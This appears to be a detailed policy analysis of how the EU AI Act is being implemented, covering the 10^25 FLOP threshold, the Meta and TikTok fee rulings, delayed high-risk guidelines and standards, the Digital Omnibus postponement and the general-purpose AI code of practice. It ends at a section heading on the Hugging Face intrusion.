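Many of these estimates are rough because developers often don't disclose their compute. When they don't, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark results. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. The Commission has better information about providers that notify it, but it would face the same difficulty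 with a provider that did not notify it.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) looked at 10^26, the threshold that California later adopted. The first model it estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projected that, if trends continued, about 30 notable models would be above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections are uncertain, ranging from about 10 models by 2027 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one, but even the conservative scenario reaches 61 by 2030. The report concluded that regulators using a compute threshold would have to raise it over time or cope with a large number of models.

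The Commission knew about the problem early in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. The Commission put a measure on enforcement procedures first and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing them beyond 2026.

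The Commission can review the threshold without changing it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission began enforcing the rules in August with the threshold still at 10^25. If it adopted a delegated act now, the objection period would normally run until March 2027, or until June if Parliament or the Council extended it.

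### Meta, TikTok and the wrong instrument

Two rulings from September 2025 suggest that it would be risky for the Commission to avoid this procedure by setting a new test in guidelines or individual decisions.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on how many people use each service in an average month. In March 2023, the Commission adopted a delegated act on how to calculate the fees, but did not include its method for counting users. In November 2023, it attached a common method, based on data from outside companies, to the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's fees.

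Both companies sued, and on September 10, 2025, the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *Digital Services Act* (2025), the counting method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee and therefore belonged in a delegated act. eucrim's *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd (Dublin, Ireland) vs. European Commission* adds that the Commission had upset the balance between the EU institutions. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but they had no such power over the fee decisions.

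The companies won less than this suggests. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court upheld the Commission's right to adopt a common counting method. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether such a method could fairly be based on data from outside companies. The court also found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the rulings become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

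The rulings are not final. The Commission appealed in the Meta case on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling* that TikTok faces an appeal too. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either appeal by early December 2026. Meta has also challenged its 2025 fee, according to MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again*. The 2023 decisions have remained in effect for three years, more than one of them since the General Court found that the Commission had used the wrong instrument.

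The AI Act has a similar structure. Article 51 requires the Commission to use delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Suppose the Commission decided informally that a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores above 80% on a set of tests, and then used that cutoff to reject a provider's arguments. The provider could reply that the cutoff was an essential element of the decision and belonged in a delegated act. The Commission would answer that it had weighed all the evidence about one model, as the Act allows, but that answer would become less convincing each time it reused the cutoff.

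The Commission may already have overstepped in a footnote to the guidelines. The footnote makes the Commission's one-third rule for modified models a second trigger for the duty to notify, alongside the 10^25 threshold, when the original model has high-impact capabilities. No delegated act contains that rule. Unlike the fee decisions, the guidelines aren't binding, but a fine for failing to notify would bind the company that received it.

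A company that won such a case might also get a stronger remedy than Meta did. The General Court was able to preserve the fees because Meta and TikTok owed a fee under any method. If a model was classified as having systemic risk only because of an informal test, its provider might owe no safety duties once a court struck down the test. That gives the Commission a reason to use the slower procedure even if it wins its appeals, particularly for a test it plans to apply to many models.

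### Raise it, keep it or test for capabilities

Raising the threshold would remove models that few people still consider dangerous. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on the list, and 13 of those are below 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must meet the same safety duties as the leading companies, and if they release their models openly, they lose the exemptions the Act gives other open-source developers. The AI Office has limited staff to supervise them all. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit.

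Raising the threshold to 10^26, however, would leave only two of the 25 models above it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. It would have excluded GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models of early 2025. The Commission would also stop receiving notifications about models between the old and new thresholds, because the duty to notify comes from the same presumption.

The argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that training is becoming more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match an old 10^25 model with an eighth as many operations, or about 1.3 × 10^24. The threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch, and raising it would miss more of them. Article 51 lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to adjust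 the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

Which of these matters more depends on whether a model's danger is relative to the frontier or absolute. If the main risks come from abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for, the law should follow the frontier and stop covering older models as defenses catch up. The Act defines high-impact capabilities this way, which supports a higher threshold. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so after a better model appears, and the danger may grow if such a model becomes cheap enough for hundreds of companies to train. For risks like that, the Act's definition seems wrong, and raising the threshold would only bring the number into line with it.

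Capability tests would measure danger more directly than training compute, which has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark results, because these models score higher partly by using more computation when they answer. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to them since August 2.

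But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when safeguards are still easy to plan, while a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model. Test results also depend on the testers' effort and the tools they give the model. A fixed passing score would go out of date too, probably faster than a fixed number of operations does. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for alternatives that smaller companies can apply easily, though few serious capability tests are easy to apply.

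The best use of Article 51 is probably a single delegated act that raises the threshold moderately, perhaps to 3 × 10^25, and adds a capability indicator to catch efficient models below it. That would stop covering about half of the models with known compute estimates but still cover nearly all the leading ones. It would also give the capability test the legal basis that the Meta and TikTok rulings seem to require. However, the Commission would soon have to raise the threshold again. Epoch AI's main projection has the compute of the largest training runs growing 4.6-fold a year, so keeping pace would require a tenfold increase about every 18 months.

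## High-risk AI in the EU: late guidelines and late standards

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning the products people use, rather than the models behind them. Its most extensive duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For many systems, these requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Commission was supposed to explain by February 2026 which systems are high-risk, and two European standards bodies were to work out in detail how to comply. Both were late, so Parliament and the Council postponed the requirements in a law that took effect six days before August 2.

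### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a "safety component" of one. It applies only if an outside body must assess the product. The second category covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and border control.

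A provider can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool that only sorts incoming applications by date might qualify. The provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Companies are therefore the first to interpret "significant risk", much as they are under California's law, but national authorities in the EU can demand to see the assessment.

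The product route has its own vague term, "safety component". European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, acknowledges that the original definition did not let providers work out whether their systems qualified, and rewrites it. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. For example, AI that shortens waiting times for a lift serves convenience, which points to exclusion, but it still counts if a fault could also make the doors close on someone. The provider now has to judge what could go wrong, which is probably a better question than the old one but not always an easier one.

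### What a standard on accuracy would have to settle

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a figure. No single figure could suit both a medical scanner and a hiring tool.

If 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. A tool that finds 45 of the suitable applicants but also accepts 95 unsuitable ones makes 100 mistakes, so it is only 90% accurate, although it is far more useful. A standard would first have to say which errors to count. It might set separate limits on how many suitable applicants a tool rejects and how many unsuitable ones it accepts.

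It would then have to say how much testing is enough. The second tool found 90% of the suitable applicants, but with only 50 of them in the test, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Reducing that to two points would take nearly 900 suitable applicants. An acceptable overall rate can also hide a much worse rate for one group, such as women or people over 50, and the provider would need about as many suitable applicants again for each group it wanted to check separately.

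Whether 90% is good enough depends on how well human recruiters do and on how much weight one gives to a person who loses a job because of a software error, so statistics can't settle it. A committee could avoid the question by standardising only the procedure, so that each provider chooses a measure, tests its system properly and reports the result. The Act already requires providers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Under such a standard, though, each provider would still decide what "appropriate" means.

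In February 2026, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to assess standards. It was replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reproducible test for a legal term like "appropriate" without interpreting it.

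### Guidance measured against the deadlines

The Commission has published guidelines on several parts of the Act, usually very close to the day companies had to comply.

| Duties | Date they applied | Commission's guidelines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | February 4, 2025 | 2 days after |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | July 18, 2025 | 15 days before |
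| Transparency, such as labelling AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 13 days before |
| High-risk classification | Originally August 2, 2026, for listed uses | Due February 2, 2026; drafts on May 19, 2026 | No final text four months after the original date |

The two-day gap on prohibited practices probably did little harm, even though it looks the worst, because the Act's penalties did not apply until August 2025. A company that sold an emotion-recognition tool for offices still had to decide without official help whether to withdraw it, and one that was too cautious lost sales unnecessarily.

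EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on August 2. That was thirteen days after the guidelines were published, which is short notice for changing a product. But the legislators gave companies until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, so those companies had about four and a half months to act on the guidelines.

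High-risk classification needed the most notice, since a provider may have to redesign a product, collect new test data and arrange an outside assessment. The Act therefore set a deadline for the guidelines six months before the duties were due to apply. This was the only one of the four cases in which the Commission had a specific deadline, and it missed it. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that a week before the deadline, the senior official Renate Nikolay said the guidelines had to provide legal certainty and the Commission needed more time. The law firm adds that member states were struggling to appoint enforcers.

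The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on May 19, 106 days late, in three parts: general principles, the product route and the list of uses. It includes practical examples, as the Act requires. The consultation was due to close on June 23, but the Commission extended it by a month, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). If companies' duties had started on the original date, they would have had ten days to prepare after the extended consultation closed, with only a draft to work from. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026 and does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

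The Commission wrote the drafts on the assumption that the duties would start later, although neither Parliament nor the Council had formally voted on the delay. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) remarked that industry had received the guidance it had asked for just as the deadlines moved. If the Commission keeps its promise, providers of listed systems will have the final text at least eleven months before their duties start, which is much more notice than companies got in the other three cases.

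### How a technical standard gains legal force

A hiring company can use guidelines to find out that its software is high-risk, but it will find little in them about how to test that software. Under EU product law since 1985, legislators have written "essential requirements" and left such details to standards bodies, where engineers translate the requirements into specifications.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft, and the national bodies then put it out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. After revisions, the national bodies hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the approved text against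 the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step lawyers call citing the standard.

Citation gives the standard its legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. An authority can still challenge this, but the burden of proof is on the authority. Providers may comply in some other way, but then they must show that their own method meets a requirement like "appropriate" accuracy. Few small companies would choose to do that if they could buy a standard instead.

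### Forty-one months for the first standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than a year before the AI Act became law. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, and the two bodies missed it. In June 2025, the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

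The standards may be late partly because work on them started early. The drafters began with a proposal that legislators were still changing, and the Commission did not update its request to match the final Act until ten months after the Act entered into force. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and also found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

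Using an existing standard might have saved time. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that had been available since 2023, could serve for the Act's rules on quality management (a company's internal procedures for keeping its products compliant). It decided that "risk" meant too different things in the two texts, so the committee had to write a new standard. The decision seems right in principle, since the Act is about risks to the people a system affects, and a company can manage risks to its own business well while harming those people.

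In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to speed up the standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

By mid-October 2026, providers had one finished standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote on it closed on June 11. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was 41 months after the first request for standards but only four months after the vote, so drafting and agreement took nearly all the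 time. The standard covers how a company organises its work and does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be. Standards for the Act's other requirements were still in development in October.

The next standards will also need the Commission's review. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on cybersecurity, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 and is due to be published on January 12, 2027. If the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did for EN 18286, providers could rely on it from April, less than eight months before the postponed duties begin. This assumes that the planned publication date holds better than earlier ones did.

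### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. A committee of member states examines the specifications before the Commission adopts them as binding legal acts. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that doesn't must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

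The missed deadlines gave the Commission a good case for using this power from August 2025, but it chose not to. It told the Ombudsman that it valued standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. It would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The Commission has reasonable grounds for holding back on common specifications. Officials would need to make the same technical choices as the committee, probably with fewer experts, and companies might spend money following a specification that a standard replaced a year later. But guidance is a poor substitute, because it brings no presumption of conformity. The Commission's reluctance also weakened its position with CEN and CENELEC, which had little reason to fear losing the work if they missed another deadline.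 A short common specification on one requirement, such as how to measure and report accuracy, would have made the threat of taking over the work more credible and given companies something to rely on.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On November 19, 2025, the Commission instead proposed to change the dates, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on June 16, 2026. The Council approved the law on June 29, and the two institutions signed it on July 8. It was published in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27. These dates come from the Official Journal, the authoritative record. The European Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as May 29.

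| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators amended the statute in about seven months, while the standards bodies took almost six times as long to produce one usable standard. Statutes are normally the slowest instrument to change, but setting a new date required no technical work, and everyone involved faced the same deadline.

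The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set period after it confirmed that standards or other help was available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around those, and the Commission can't control when the duties start by choosing when to give its confirmation. But the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

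In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on missing standards and guidance and on member states that had not set up their authorities in time. They thought keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The lack of assessment bodies may be their strongest argument. Some products need approval from an outside body that a member state has designated, and without one, a provider could not lawfully sell such a product even if it were safe.

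One argument for keeping the original dates is that the standards are voluntary. The Act never made its duties depend on them, and a careful company could have tested its hiring software and recorded the results without one. The delay also means that applicants rejected by faulty software lose 16 months of protection. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties. Similar pressure continued in November, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

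The delay also has a permanent effect, because a provider that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling the same type under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies therefore gained 16 more months to put listed systems on the market and keep them outside the new duties. The exemption is less valuable for software that needs frequent updates, but it could last for years for a hiring tool that a company mostly leaves alone.

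Others doubt that more time will solve anything. Under the regulation, the Commission is supposed to make sure that standards and guidance are ready "in due time", but nothing happens automatically if they aren't. The regulation also sets some new deadlines for guidance. By August 1, 2027, the Commission must explain how makers of AI-enabled products can comply with both the Act and other safety laws, a year before those makers' duties under the Act apply. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due on September 2, 2027, only three months before the first group of duties applies. The last time the Commission had a deadline of this kind, it published only a draft, more than three months late.

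A postponement like this also creates a bad incentive. Companies help write the standards, and they have now seen that late standards can delay the law, so a company that dislikes the duties has less reason than before to help the committee finish. This is true even if nobody stalled on purpose, and many companies would have preferred clear standards to uncertainty. Because of this incentive, a second postponement would do more damage than the first.

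Parliament and the Council handled another part of the same law better. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general-purpose image generator if producing such images is a foreseeable outcome and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is as vague as "appropriate", but the legislators explained it in the preamble by listing measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They published the explanation together with the rule, 131 days before the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Of the Commission's guidelines in force, only those on transparency were published similarly far ahead of the rules they explain, and only for the rule on marking the output of systems already on the market.

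### Private drafting and public law

Once the Commission cites a standard on accuracy, that standard, written by private organisations, will in practice determine how many mistakes a hiring tool may make. EU courts have dealt with this arrangement in two cases, neither about AI.

In the first case, the builder James Elliott Construction had used stone fill under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone swelled and cracked the building, so the builder sued the supplier. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, so the Court can interpret it. The Court stressed that the Commission requests each standard, monitors the work in detail and checks the result.

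The Court of Justice is therefore the final interpreter of AI standards as well as of the Act. If two national authorities disagree about how a provider should measure accuracy under a cited standard, a national court can refer the question to the Court. An answer may take about two years, as it did in the builder's case, which reached the Court in 2014.

The ruling also made it harder for the Commission to deny responsibility for what standards contain. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, who can advise but cannot vote and do not write the standards. It can reject a finished text, but says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Since the ruling, it has tightened its checks, partly to avoid lawsuits. The tighter checks make cited standards easier to defend but probably delay them.

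In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for free copies of several standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies earn money by selling their standards, and the Commission refused on copyright grounds. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission on March 5, 2024. It held that people must be able to read the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of it. A job applicant or a journalist can now ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286 on the same basis.

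The drafting stage remains closed to the public after the ruling. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents, agendas and minutes within their committees, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part or whom those people work for. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to drafting documents.

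The committee's experts make the main choices during drafting. The finished text of an accuracy standard would show which errors count, but not which alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have usually settled the structure. Readers who don't know who employs the experts also can't tell whose interests a compromise served.

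Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, had complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on the standards. The Commission replied that industry must play a central role because it has the expertise and will use the standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure may understate industry's influence, because an independent consultant may have industry clients. The complaint had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's makeup, and the membership list does not give employers.

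Small companies and consumers also have some influence over the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, provides the convenor of the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and the European consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund such participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. These sums cover their work on standards for every kind of product, whereas a large technology company can assign several engineers to AI standards alone for years. Slow procedures favor those who can afford to stay until the end. Faster drafting might therefore make participation more equal, unless the speed comes from handing the drafts to a small group, as the October 2025 measures did.

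Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026, fourteen months after opening it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Publishing the experts' employers and the minutes would be a good start. It would add almost nothing to the drafting time and would let outsiders judge the claim that industry dominates before the committee finishes the standards on accuracy and human oversight.

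## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Article 56 of the AI Act called for a voluntary code of practice by May 2, 2025, so providers of general-purpose models did not have to wait for a technical standard. Independent experts wrote the code, companies and campaigners argued over the drafts, and most of the large Western developers then agreed to follow it. The code is an interpretation of the Act that the regulated companies helped negotiate.

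### Nine months and four texts

The AI Office opened the process on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups. It had appointed 13 outside experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

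The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The work took a little over nine months from the opening meeting, compared with 87 days for the Commission's guidelines and 41 months for the standards bodies.

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. By early August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board had assessed the code as adequate, meaning that its measures cover the Act's duties. Without that assessment, signing the code would bring no legal advantage. The assessment took about three weeks, and a rejection would have been surprising, since the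 AI Office had organized the drafting from the start.

### Who signed and who objected

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point, at least about external testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which seems to let the provider choose, while the code makes outside evaluators the normal case. But the code is voluntary, so Meta was free to comply with the Act in another way.

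Civil society groups thought model providers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that providers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Rights groups and some of the members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected when the chairs moved fundamental rights risks to a list that providers would merely consider. Creative industry bodies also raised concerns about how the EU was applying the Act to general-purpose models, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*.

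Complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs struck the right balance. The providers had a structural advantage over campaign groups because they could threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. The chairs had good reason to meet the providers separately, since only the providers knew whether a measure would work inside their laboratories. But publishing full notes of those meetings would have let the other participants see which changes came from technical advice and which from bargaining.

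### From "assess and mitigate" to a procedure

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it prescribes no method. The code's safety and security chapter sets out a method in ten commitments. A provider first writes a safety framework, which includes the level of risk it considers acceptable. For each model, it then identifies the risks, studies them through tests and other evidence, and compares the results with that level. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may go ahead with the model only once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

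| Step | What the code settles | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic |
| Study them | Tests of the model, usually with outside evaluators | Which tests to run, and who is qualified to run them |
| Accept or reject the risk | Measurable levels of capability, with a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |
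| Secure the model | Protection must cover insiders as well as outside attackers | How capable an attacker to prepare for |
| Report serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether an event is a serious incident |

The third row matters most. Suppose two companies test their models for hacking ability and get the same results. One has set its limit at breaking into a small, poorly defended network, and the other at a large, well-defended one. A model that can break into only the small network would be unacceptable at the first company without further safeguards but acceptable at the second, even though both followed the procedure.

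Developers therefore still interpret "systemic risk" first, as they interpret their own frameworks under California's law. The code differs in prescribing what a framework must contain and giving the AI Office access to it. The office can tell a company that its limit is too high, but the code contains no figure for the office to cite.

The code's choice of compulsory risks is also an interpretation. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to those rights alongside the code's four risks. Under the code, a provider has to consider whether its model threatens fundamental rights on a large scale, but it can conclude that no such risk is systemic and assess it no further.

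### Interpreting Commitment 8

A code that explains a law can itself need interpretation. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. On October 28, 2026, more than fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report devoted to that commitment. Its research question is "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?"

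The commitment has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must define and assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, "owning" the risk (managing it day to day), supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving independent assurance that the system works. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". The report focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

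The report uses the methods that EU lawyers apply to legislation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation draws on the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation is based on the provision's purpose. The report also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has practical effect. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

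A small developer might want its head of research both to own a risk and to monitor how the company manages it. The code lists these responsibilities separately, which suggests two people, but it also lets companies adapt the arrangement to their size and structure. The purpose of monitoring strongly favours separation, because people rarely check their own work well. The allowance for size might let a company of thirty people share the monitoring with an outside adviser, but a company of three thousand could hardly justify the same arrangement.

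The checklist will probably help compliance staff, who now have three layers of text to read before they write their own framework. But a research report has even less formal authority than the Commission's guidelines, and this one came out almost three months after enforcement began, when companies should already have assigned these responsibilities. This is a slow way to clarify the chapter, since just one of its ten commitments took more than fifteen months.

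### What a signature is worth

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission called following the code a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". It will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. A company that signs only one chapter gets these benefits only for that chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the code's, and warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to explain its safety work by comparing it with the code.

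Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission could accept that a provider took every measure in the code and still find that the provider broke the Act. But the Commission would struggle to justify that finding because it had assessed the same measures as adequate, and the provider could argue that it was entitled to rely on that assessment. A company that can prove it did what the code requires may therefore be nearly as well protected as one that followed a standard. This is harder to prove where the code only asks for something "appropriate".

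The Commission regards the code as temporary, until harmonised standards replace it. The Commission can approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code "general validity" in the EU. It does not appear to have done so, and it is unclear how much approval would change for a company that refused to sign.

Updating the code is formally easier than changing the 10^25 threshold, because neither Parliament nor the Council can veto a new version. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge, but no interval is set. Companies that signed one version have not agreed to the next, however, and some might refuse to sign a demanding revision. The AI Office can settle smaller questions in a taskforce of signatories that it chairs, though outsiders have less say there than they had when the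 code was drafted.

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have revised the code. Providers must keep their own frameworks current, so they can adapt to a new kind of test or safeguard without a revision. This works less well when the duty itself is in doubt, as events in the summer of 2026 showed.

### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. The scientific panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

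The first formal requests went out 22 days later. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

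If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one. Companies can also learn something from the questions about how the AI Office interprets the Act. A developer that has given outside evaluators only brief access now knows that the office considers the length of access relevant, even though no decision or guideline specifies how much is enough.

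### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a "serious incident"?

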